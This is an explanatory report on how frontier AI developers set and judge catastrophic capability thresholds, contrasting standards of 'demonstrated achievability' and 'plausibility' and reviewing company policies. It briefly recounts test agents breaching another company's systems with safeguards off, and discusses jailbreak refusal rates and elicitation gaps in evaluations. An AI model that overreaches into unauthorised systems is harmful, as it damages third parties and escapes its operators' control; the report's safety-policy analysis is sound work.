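# How real must a catastrophic AI capability be before it limits a model's release?

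## What capability thresholds are and what they decide

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which a company's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards or limits on the model's release. Developers apply these thresholds to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. The thresholds most often address biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company policies by METR, a research group that tests AI models.

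Developers broadly agree on what should happen once a model crosses a threshold, but much less on how to tell whether it has. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists how to tell among the field's open questions. The thresholds describe real-world harm, but most of the evidence about whether a model has crossed one comes from tests.

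### From a threat to a decision

Most of the policies rest on a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a think-tank primer, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. People can agree to this promise even if they disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive, because the safeguards are required only once a model has the capability. Sceptics therefore expect to do little beyond the testing, while those who expect dangerous models soon know that safeguards would be required just as soon.

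A capability threshold starts with a threat model, which specifies who might cause a harm, with what resources and by what steps. The primer details one in which a reasonably talented person wants a chemical or biological weapon but has no relevant training and no expert to consult. The worry is that an AI model could take the expert's place. The resulting threshold is the ability to advise such a person, in a back-and-forth exchange, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

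Next, the developer tests the model. People then read the results and decide whether the model has reached the threshold, rather than relying on a test score alone. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. The group works from one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

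The last link is the consequence of crossing the threshold. In the weapons example, the developer may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice from it. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so well that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can do neither should not deploy the model, or even store it. Under OpenAI's two levels, a model at "High" needs safeguards before deployment, and a model at "Critical" also needs them during development. Of the twelve policies METR compared, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

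On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough and released Astra to the public two days after the announcement, so crossing the threshold changed the timing and terms of the release but did not prevent it.

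The main alternatives to capability thresholds are compute, risk and outcome thresholds. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model; *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Compute is easy to measure, but better data and algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less of it. For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accepts compute only as a first filter for models that need closer examination. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm directly, as aviation regulators do when they cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but frontier AI lacks the accident records that support such a number in aviation. To set an outcome threshold, a developer identifies an intolerable result and then assesses whether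 the model would uniquely enable a scenario that leads to it. Meta has taken this approach. The Frontier Model Forum presents capability thresholds as a workable compromise because they are more closely tied to harm than compute and easier to measure than risk, though they can miss how people will actually use a system. A company may need more than one kind of threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, depends on compute thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework does not.

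### What "release" can mean

A developer can keep a trained model in-house, where staff may still use it to write code or run experiments. This is already a kind of deployment, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats it as a separate stage between research and external release. Internal use also carries risks. Earlier in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cyber test called ExploitGym compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, although OpenAI had not released the agents to the public. For Astra, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation, which checks whether the model stays within its instructions, before anyone could use the model internally.

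A wider form is access for vetted users. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, may exempt trusted users from some of its filters. When it first planned such a system in 2024, it proposed to vet partners on their trustworthiness and on how beneficial their intended use was. The exemptions exist because the same knowledge is useful to attackers and defenders, so a filter that stops attackers will also obstruct defenders.

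Next comes general access through a service, where anyone can use the model but it runs on the developer's computers. The developer can therefore watch for abuse, close an account or tighten a filter after someone finds a way round it. A developer can also release one model in several of these forms at once. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that the public got Astra with its strongest cyber abilities held back, while a small group of testers got those as well. OpenAI conceded that the limits would also block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own security weaknesses.

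Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy can run the model privately and, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, undo the training that made it refuse dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall those copies if it later finds that it underestimated the model. If it had offered the model only as a service, it could correct the mistake, at least for future users. The same uncertain test result may therefore be good enough to justify offering a model as a service but much too weak to justify publishing its weights.

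### The ladder of evidence

Tests differ in how closely they resemble the harm developers are worried about. The easiest to run are written knowledge tests. One common set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, contains questions about biology, chemistry and computer security related to what an attacker would want to know. A computer can administer and mark such a test quickly, and developers use the scores to compare a new model with older ones they have already judged safe.

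The next step up is to test practical tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes tests aimed at bottlenecks, the particular skills that experts believe attackers need but lack. If most beginners fail because of poor laboratory technique, the test should measure whether the model can help a beginner complete a laboratory procedure. In a simple version, testers might show the model a photograph of a half-finished experiment and ask what has gone wrong. The value of these tests depends on whether the experts have picked the right bottleneck.

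Human trials remove some of that guesswork. Researchers give one group of people the model and another group only ordinary resources such as search engines and textbooks, then compare how many in each group complete a task. The difference is the model's uplift, or how much using it increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Ideally, the task would be the harm itself. The Carnegie Endowment describes such an experiment, in which novices with basic equipment try to make and release an actual weapon, and explains why nobody could run it. Real trials instead use a pathogen that does not spread between humans, or test only a few of the hardest steps.

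End-to-end exercises test all the steps in sequence, because a person who can manage each one separately may still fail to complete them together. A biology exercise has to remain a simulation, whereas security experts can attack real software on machines they own. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a hardened web browser. The model found unknown flaws and built a complete attack in which opening a single file let the attack escape the browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer. That result is close to direct evidence of the capability OpenAI was trying to measure, although the target was a single browser on a test machine, not a defended organisation with staff watching its network.

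Real incidents, in which a model has taken part in actual harm, rank highest. The Hugging Face breach is one. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test, as Fried reported, and believes they would have prevented the breach. The incident is therefore strong evidence of what the agents could do but much weaker evidence of what a customer could have made them do. A lack of incidents before release proves little, because a model used only inside the company has had few chances to cause one.

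Errors occur at every level. A model may do badly because the testers put too little effort into elicitation, which means bringing out its best performance. Anthropic (2026) records in the public log of changes to its policy that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model may also do well because the answers were in its training data. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI was worried about this problem and built a new test from 20 more recently published flaws. Astra did well on that test too, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

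The lower levels also have a limitation that matters for thresholds. A written test is deliberately easier than causing the harm, so if a model fails it despite a serious effort at elicitation, the developer has a decent argument that the model could not replace an expert adviser. If the model passes, the developer can no longer make that argument, but the result doesn't establish that the model could replace one. Some policies therefore include a buffer, requiring safeguards once tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer whose model clears the known bottlenecks may either add safeguards as a precaution or conduct a more demanding assessment.

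### How the policies came about

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Its tiers, the AI Safety Levels, were loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. OpenAI followed with its first Preparedness Framework, dated 18 December 2023 in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one.

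Governments then made this practice mandatory. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act require large developers to set out how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. All three draw on the company frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI (2026) published its separate governance framework that May to show how its practices align with the Californian and European rules.

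The two companies that started this practice have had difficulty with their own policies. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to doing the latter alone. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building.

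### A model that passes every written test

A hypothetical developer has a new model that correctly answers every question in every written biology test it can find, including new questions that cannot have been in the model's training data. No novice has used the model in a laboratory, nobody has tried to use it for harm, and there has been no incident. Under the company's policy, a model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.

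Anthropic has faced a similar case. Explaining its February revision, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that these results are not a strong argument that the risk is high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are released before such trials finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty about the risk gave it only a weak argument for asking other companies to do the same.

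The hypothetical developer must also decide whether its model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the model needs strong protections before release, and the developer cannot publish the weights. If it has not, the policy gives no reason to restrict its release, even as published weights, which nobody can recall. The developer's only evidence is perfect scores on tests of knowledge, but the threshold is defined by what a person could do with the model's help.

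## Demonstrated achievability and plausibility defined

A developer's standard of feasibility is its rule for how real a danger must be before a threshold counts as crossed. A model that answers every written biology question correctly may cross the developer's threshold under one standard but not under another. Most disputes are over which of two such standards to use.

Under demonstrated achievability, a model crosses the threshold only when tests, trials or real events show that people can use it to carry out the harmful task under realistic conditions. Even perfect exam scores do not meet this standard, because they do not show anyone carrying out the task. Under plausibility, a model crosses the threshold when there is a specific, credible path from access to the model to the harm, even if nobody has shown that the path works. Exam scores can help establish such a path. For example,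 if novices usually fail because they lack expert advice, scores suggesting that the model can provide that advice are evidence for much of the path.

Before defining "realistic" and "credible", we need to clarify "feasible", which people use to answer four different questions at once.

### Four questions inside one word

People who ask how real a capability must be may be asking what the model must be able to do. A threshold might describe a model that can coach a novice through one laboratory procedure, or one that can guide the novice to a working weapon. Whether a model fits either description doesn't depend on whether anyone has tested it.

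The standard of proof, or how strong the evidence must be, is a separate matter. One developer might act on an expert's reasoned suspicion, while another might wait for a controlled trial.

The burden of proof decides the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a safety team puts the chance that its model has crossed the threshold at 30%. The company will release the model if its rule is to restrict only when it is 95% confident that the model has crossed, but will hold it back if its rule is to release only when it is 95% confident that the model has not. At any estimate between 5% and 95%, the side with the burden of proof loses. Under a standard of "more likely than not", the burden hardly matters, because one answer or the other nearly always has more than half the probability.

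Finally, people may be assuming different conditions of use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of its members' practice, describes two types of threshold. A developer first considers whether the model could enable extreme harm without additional safeguards. If it could, the developer then considers whether the model is safe enough to deploy with those safeguards in place. The same model can exceed the first threshold but not the second, so "Is the harm feasible with this model?" can have two correct answers, depending on whether safeguards are assumed. The developer must also make assumptions about whether users get a chat window or the weights, what tools they connect to the model, and how hard they work to elicit its capabilities.

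Because these questions are independent, a policy can combine a demanding threshold with a weak standard of proof, or the reverse. Suppose Company A's threshold is a model that can take an untrained person from a first idea to the release of a pandemic virus, and the company treats a model as having crossed it once its experts can describe a credible path to that result. Company B's threshold is a model that improves a novice's performance at any single step of the work, but the company waits for a controlled trial to show the improvement with 95% confidence. Company A may well restrict the model with the perfect exam scores, while Company B, which has no trial, will release it. A comparison based only on the capabilities each policy describes would wrongly rank Company A as more permissive, because its threshold describes a far more dangerous model.

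### A chance of success, given a serious attempt

Moral and political philosophers study feasibility because many of them think people cannot have a duty to do what is infeasible. None of the philosophers discussed here was writing about AI, and applying their work to capability thresholds is this report's interpretation.

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, define feasibility as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". They reject mere possibility as too weak a test. No law of logic or nature prevents a person with no medical knowledge from performing a delicate brain operation correctly, but it isn't feasible for that person. They also reject likelihood, which is too strict. A father may be so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed instead of watching his daughter's hockey game, but going is still feasible because he would get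 there if he tried.

The condition that someone tries suits capability thresholds well, because a developer can hope to learn from testing a model how an attempted biological attack would go. Testing reveals little about whether anyone will attempt one, which depends on politics, policing and malice. The overall risk depends on both, but a model is no less capable when no terrorist is interested in using it.

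How high must the chance of success be? Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, separates a yes-or-no test from a matter of degree. On the yes-or-no test, an outcome O is feasible if some agent has an available action A that gives it any chance at all:

P(O | A) > 0

Only hard constraints, such as the laws of nature or the absolute limit of a budget, make an outcome infeasible in this sense. The degree of feasibility is the probability of the outcome given the best action open to the agent:

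SF(O) = P(O | best A)

Soft constraints, such as economic conditions, institutions and culture, lower this probability without making success impossible. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith had earlier described a feasible state of affairs as roughly one "we could actually bring about". They used both tests, with hard constraints excluding some options and soft constraints ranking the rest. Lawford-Smith came to prefer treating feasibility as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no test lenient enough to allow worthwhile reforms rules out very little.

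The yes-or-no test would be nearly useless as an AI threshold, because a very lucky novice might succeed with almost any chatbot, and so almost every model would cross it. With a probability, the developer can set a level, for example that novices who use the model have at least a 10% chance of completing the weapon. The reference to the best action also matters because it directs attention to what an attacker could achieve by using the model skilfully, which a tester won't discover by typing in one careless question.

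Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, works through several difficulties with this approach, including luck. She might accidentally repair the heart of a guest who is having a heart attack, but open-heart surgery is still not feasible for her. She assumes that an action is feasible only if success is at least 50% likely, but allows that the right figure could be lower or higher. For catastrophic harm, 50% seems much too high, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. The meaning of "feasible" doesn't determine the right figure, so a developer has to choose it by considering how bad the harm would be and how easily people could repeat the attempt.

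It is also hard to judge whether an action is feasible for someone who cannot bring themselves to try, perhaps because of a phobia or utter exhaustion. Stemplowska proposes asking whether any incentive, however extravagant, would get the person to try. If one would, the person was only unwilling, and the action was feasible. Similarly, when a model refuses a dangerous request, the refusal shows how it behaves with its safeguards in place, not whether it has the underlying ability. Evaluators can check for that ability by testing a version that has had no safety training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists this among the possible advantages evaluators have over attackers.

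The conditional definition has more trouble with groups. If everyone on Earth who was able to touch their own nose next Tuesday tried to do it, they would almost certainly succeed. The definition therefore makes this more feasible than a football team's plan for scoring a goal, which Stemplowska finds absurd. Lawford-Smith avoids part of the problem by counting only individuals and organised groups as agents, and by treating everyone else's motivation as a soft constraint. In a threat model, the developer likewise has to say who the attacker is and count the need to recruit others as an obstacle. An attack that requires a virologist, a supplier and a smuggler is not feasible merely because it would work if all three tried.

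The definition must also include time, so a claim about what people can do with a model needs to state the period it covers. Users can learn new techniques and build better tools after the model's release, just as Lawford-Smith, who cannot speak Portuguese, can enrol in a class and learn it later.

With these additions, demonstrated achievability means that someone has shown that a specified attacker who makes a serious attempt with the model has at least a stated chance of completing the harmful task within a stated period. The conditions are realistic if they include the obstacles that such an attacker would meet. The definition requires both that the attacker could do this and that someone has shown it. A dangerous model that nobody has tested properly meets only the first requirement, so it counts as safe enough to release under this standard.

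### Plausible, not merely conceivable

The precautionary principle holds that uncertainty about a serious threat does not excuse inaction, and writers on it have had to decide which threats deserve attention. They were mostly concerned with health and the environment, so applying their work to AI thresholds again goes beyond what they claimed. A 2005 definition from COMEST, UNESCO's ethics commission for science and technology, reproduced in New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle*, calls for action against "morally unacceptable harm that is scientifically plausible but uncertain". Under this definition, nobody has to prove the harm first, but there must be some scientific support for expecting it.

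According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the philosopher David Resnik holds that people should take reasonable measures against threats that are both plausible and serious. He considers a threat plausible if scientific arguments support it. Those arguments might show that the threat is coherent, resembles a known case or has a precedent. Resnik also separates plausibility from probability, so people may accept a threat as plausible while thinking it almost impossible that it will ever happen.

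Stephen Gardiner sets a similar requirement in his defence of the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option with the least bad worst case. He defends the rule only if four conditions hold. Reliable probabilities must be unavailable, the decision-makers must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the options they reject must have unacceptable outcomes, and the outcomes considered must be "realistic", so that only credible threats count. Without the last condition, anyone could block any choice by imagining a bad enough result.

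Someone could imagine a translation model causing a pandemic by translating a virology paper for the wrong reader. Someone else could imagine, in equal detail, the same model preventing one by helping a doctor read a foreign report of an outbreak in time. Both stories are consistent with everything scientists know, and nothing favours one over the other, so neither gives a developer a reason to act.

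Developers already use a version of this distinction. The Frontier Model Forum considers special safety policies most valuable for risks with a "credible pathway to extreme harm", and says a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely. It acknowledges that developers have limited evidence about such pathways and must avoid too much speculation.

For a capability threshold, a path to catastrophe is plausible when the developer can identify the attacker and the steps, has evidence that this particular model would help where the attacker would otherwise fail, and knows of no obstacle that would block the path. If the same account would apply equally well to a much weaker model, the path is still only conceivable.

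A path can be plausible, with good support for every step, even if most attempts would fail. If an attack has six steps and the attacker has an independent 60% chance at each, the whole attack succeeds about 5% of the time. This is a weakness in the plausibility standard when a policy doesn't specify how likely success must be. Resnik's criteria provide reasons for taking a threat seriously but set no threshold for when those reasons are sufficient, so two competent teams could disagree about the same results. Writing the path down step by step at least lets outsiders see which step they disagree about.

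### Readings between the two standards

Several common phrases are close in meaning to these two standards, and people often use them interchangeably. The table gives each phrase a working definition and applies it to the model with perfect exam scores.

| Wording | When the threshold counts as crossed | The model with perfect exam scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot be ruled out | Nobody has shown with adequate confidence that the model falls short of the threshold | Crossed |
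| Plausible | A specific, credible path leads from access to the harm | Crossed, if expert advice is what the attacker lacks and no other obstacle closes the path |
| Reasonably foreseeable | A careful, well-informed developer would anticipate the harm as a real prospect | Arguable |
| More likely than not | The evidence puts the chance that the model meets the threshold's description above 50% | Undecided, because the scores alone do not give the chance |
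| Demonstrated | Tests, trials or events show that people can complete the task under realistic conditions | Not crossed |

The order is only a rough guide to strictness, because the phrases do not all measure the same thing. "Cannot be ruled out" mainly assigns the burden of proof. It can apply to a model simply because nobody has examined it, even if there is no credible path. It also needs the words "with adequate confidence", since nobody can exclude every possibility.

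"Reasonably foreseeable" refers to what the developer should have anticipated, including how people will behave. A careful company that publishes a model's weights would expect some users to remove the model's safeguards, even if it could not say who or why. A kind of misuse can therefore be foreseeable before anyone has worked out the specific path that plausibility requires. The phrase also depends on what a careful developer would know, which is debatable in a young field.

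"More likely than not" is ambiguous, although it sounds the most exact of the three. It might mean that the model probably has the capability, or that the harm will probably happen. The first meaning is the sensible one for a capability threshold. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at giving novices a 10% chance of making a weapon, and is 60% confident that its model gives them at least that chance. The model has more likely than not crossed the threshold, even though nine attempts in ten might fail and perhaps nobody will make a weapon. If the phrase referred to the harm, hardly any model would cross, because even a very dangerous capability may leave the chance of a catastrophe well below half.

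### What a passed or failed test can establish

Tests can support some of these standards better than others, because success and failure are not equally informative. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a test can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but when it fails, the testers know only that it failed with the prompts, tools and training they tried.

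Their clearest example comes from computer security. In CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a group of buffer overflow flaws, in which a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold. Project Naptime then ran the same model with new scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies tools and organises its work. With this scaffolding, it exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. The original 5% score was therefore far below the limit of the model's ability.

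Lawford-Smith's formula helps explain the asymmetry. It defines the degree of feasibility as the chance of success with the best available action, whereas a test measures the chance of success with one method. Apart from sampling error, the best method must do at least as well as the one tested. It may do far better, and many failures with other methods do not show how much better.

A lower bound measured on a test may not apply to real tasks. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard set will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from the set.

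To judge the risk of misuse, evaluators need to find only what an attacker could get out of a model, not everything it could ever do. If they have better tools and more skill than the attacker and still cannot get dangerous help from the model, the attacker probably can't either. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but in 2024 they thought it extremely likely that evaluations were missing important threats or failing to bring out what models could do. They expected evaluators to have an easier time outperforming amateurs than outperforming governments. Evaluators also lose much of their advantage if a developer publishes a model's weights or someone steals them, because attackers can then work on the model in almost the same way as the evaluators.

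Barnett and Thiergart are right that a model's failure on a test never gives a strict upper bound on its capabilities, but a developer deciding on a release usually needs only adequate confidence about what a particular attacker could do over a particular period. A thorough search by testers better equipped than that attacker can contribute to this confidence, but the model's failure means little unless the developer also reports how hard the testers tried. A company that tests carelessly should therefore have more trouble releasing its model under the "cannot be ruled out" standard, but may have less under demonstrated achievability, because careless testers are less likely to demonstrate a dangerous capability.

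### Three hard cases

Suppose a model guides novices through growing a harmless virus in a teaching laboratory, where staff have supplied the materials and set up the equipment. This demonstrates that novices can do that task in that room, but whether it demonstrates anything close to the threshold depends on what the staff did for them. If the staff only paid for ordinary equipment that an attacker could also buy, the setting may be realistic enough. If the staff prepared living cells that a novice would struggle to keep alive, they may have removed the main reason attackers fail, and the harmful task remains undemonstrated. The danger can still be plausible if the attacker has a credible way past each obstacle the staff removed. A simplified test can also understate the danger, because the novices may have had two weeks and a fixed procedure, while an attacker could have a year and choose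 an easier method.

A model that can do every part of a task but has never done the whole is harder to judge, because the same results on the parts can lead to very different results on the whole. Suppose an attack has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success. If the attacker gets one try at each step, the whole attack succeeds about 33% of the time. With up to three tries at each step, it succeeds about 96% of the time. The difference comes entirely from being able to notice a failed step and try it again, which may be easy for someone attacking a computer but difficult for someone whose cell culture has died for no visible reason. Demonstrated achievability is not met here, since nobody has completed the task. Plausibility is met if the parts cover the whole path and someone can credibly connect them. If a part is missing, the case for plausibility is weaker but may still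 hold. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model with only some of the necessary skills might acquire the rest during use, from instructions and examples in its prompt.

The last case is a task that only a rare, well-funded group could attempt. For Lawford-Smith, an outcome is feasible if any agent anywhere can bring it about, even at great cost. If the only people able to pick a vineyard's grapes live several countries away, picking them is still feasible, though perhaps not worth the cost of travel. But she also distinguishes what is feasible in general from what is feasible for a particular person, and a threshold should use the second sense. A task that requires a state laboratory therefore does not cross a threshold set for novices. Expense and rarity don't exempt the task if the policy also covers states, although they make the harm less likely.

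Evidence about such a group is difficult to get. A developer's staff may not have a government's resources, and because governments often keep their capabilities secret, the developer may not know how far short its tests fall. Demonstrated achievability would require a trial by a team of similar strength. Plausibility requires less, but the developer still needs evidence that the model would help people who are already experts. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that sophisticated attackers may have little use for a model that does not significantly exceed human ability, since they could often pursue their aims directly. They would have a reason to invest in a model that offered something new, or that did the work of many experts cheaply enough to make a much larger attack possible.

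## How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind define their thresholds mainly by what a model could do or help someone do, so a model can meet one before anyone has carried out an attack or even a trial. The companies write much less about how sure they must be that a model has the ability.

The texts change often. OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework dates from 15 April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a rewrite, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked to models approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. The new version does not seem to have appeared by early December, and the company classified Astra under the 2025 text. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, which turned out to be wrong. Anthropic's latest version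 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's came out on 17 April 2026. METR's comparison of twelve policies uses older versions of both, so it omits this year's changes.

### Which dangers get a threshold at all

OpenAI sets thresholds in only three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

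1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI would enable.
2. Measurable: it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible threat model leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using only the tools that existed before frontier AI, for example in 2021.
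5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people suffer the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the event has happened.

"Plausible" is weaker here than the plausibility standard defined earlier. OpenAI only has to identify a pathway to harm for frontier AI in general, without showing that a particular model would help anyone follow it. The company uses this criterion to decide whether to watch an area of danger, not whether a model has crossed a threshold in that area.

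In practice, whether a developer can measure a danger may matter more than how plausible the danger is. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, for which it develops threat models and tests but sets no High or Critical level. It explained that much of the necessary expertise is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. A nuclear attack would be severe and the pathway to one isn't hard to describe, but a model that was very good at designing nuclear weapons would cross no threshold in this framework. OpenAI does build safeguards against requests for help with these weapons, and it plans to consult the US government if a model shows the ability to provide it.

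In the September 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind looked for the "main foreseeable paths" from a model to severe harm. It then defined each threshold, or critical capability level, as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause the harm. If a model lacks one of those capabilities, it can't cause the harm along that path. A model that has them all "may pose" a heightened risk, so Google doesn't have to conclude that an attack would succeed. This approach is close to the plausibility standard, but its weakness is that it sets no threshold for paths nobody foresaw.

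Google DeepMind's latest *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is still built on capability levels. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels cover misuse in three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Other levels cover machine-learning research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Google added "tracked capability levels" in some domains in April 2026, according to an update to its announcement of the previous edition (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company also says it applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level.

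Google has a critical level for manipulation, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because the risk did not fit the criteria. OpenAI does include harmful manipulation in its separate document for regulators, but it calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring for manipulation after release to testing for it beforehand.

### Help for novices and help for experts

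A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means that the help must go beyond what a novice could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, the baseline OpenAI uses. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which excludes complete laypeople.

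OpenAI's threshold sets two conditions. The model must add meaningful help, and that help must enable a novice to create the threat. A model that gets novices much further than they would get without it, but still short of creating the threat, meets only the first condition. OpenAI doesn't say what share of novices must succeed. It describes the associated risk as a significant increase in the likelihood and frequency of attacks, which suggests that it means a higher chance of success rather than reliable success. The threshold also covers only creating the threat, although the company's tests cover five stages, from the first idea for a threat to its release.

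In its document for regulators, OpenAI repeats this wording and adds examples. A model at this level gives accurate, detailed information similar to what a person would get by talking to an expert, and the information leads to successful troubleshooting. A model at the level below already gives step-by-step instructions with specific parameters and troubleshoots common failures. The two descriptions differ only slightly. The hypothetical model's perfect exam scores are good evidence that it gives expert-like answers, but they don't show that a novice's troubleshooting would succeed. OpenAI also uses the same levels for disasters of very different sizes. The regulatory document covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework is about thousands of deaths.

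A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in biology in either of two ways. The first is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The second is by completing the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention, once connected to tools and equipment.

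Researchers could get fairly close to demonstrating the second alternative by having a model run an automated laboratory with a harmless organism. Nobody could responsibly demonstrate the first, because an expert would have to invent a new pandemic agent. OpenAI therefore has to accept indirect evidence, or no model will ever be judged to reach the level by that route. It seems to accept this, since it defines Critical capabilities as opening up a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent" and notes that significant safeguards may be needed against harms that have never happened. If a model does reach Critical, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

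Anthropic also has one weapons threshold for novices and another for more capable groups. In the main text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the lower threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. In the appendix, which was supposed to give the detailed definition, the wording was "obtaining, producing, or deploying". A model that could teach a novice to make an agent but not to spread it would therefore cross the threshold in the appendix but not the one in the main text.

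The appendix also had the clearest description of realistic conditions in any of these policies. Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumed the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. A laboratory could more or less turn this into a trial, though Anthropic admitted the comparison was hard to make in practice. The company also said it was unsure exactly where to draw the line, and it kept a confidential list of capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards.

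Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the phrase "significantly help" and the reference to an undergraduate degree. The threshold now covers only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The model must help people both to make or obtain the weapon and to deploy it, and no appendix says "or" instead. Each of these changes makes the threshold harder to cross. Anthropic also left out the year, the funding and the comparison with 2023, so readers can't tell what baseline to use in judging whether the model's help is significant, or how long the attacker has.

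### From uplift to substitution

Anthropic's higher threshold has changed more. In 2025 it was the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams, whether by designing new weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes or dramatically lowering technical barriers. The threshold was still based on uplift for moderately resourced expert teams until 26 May 2026, when Anthropic replaced that criterion.

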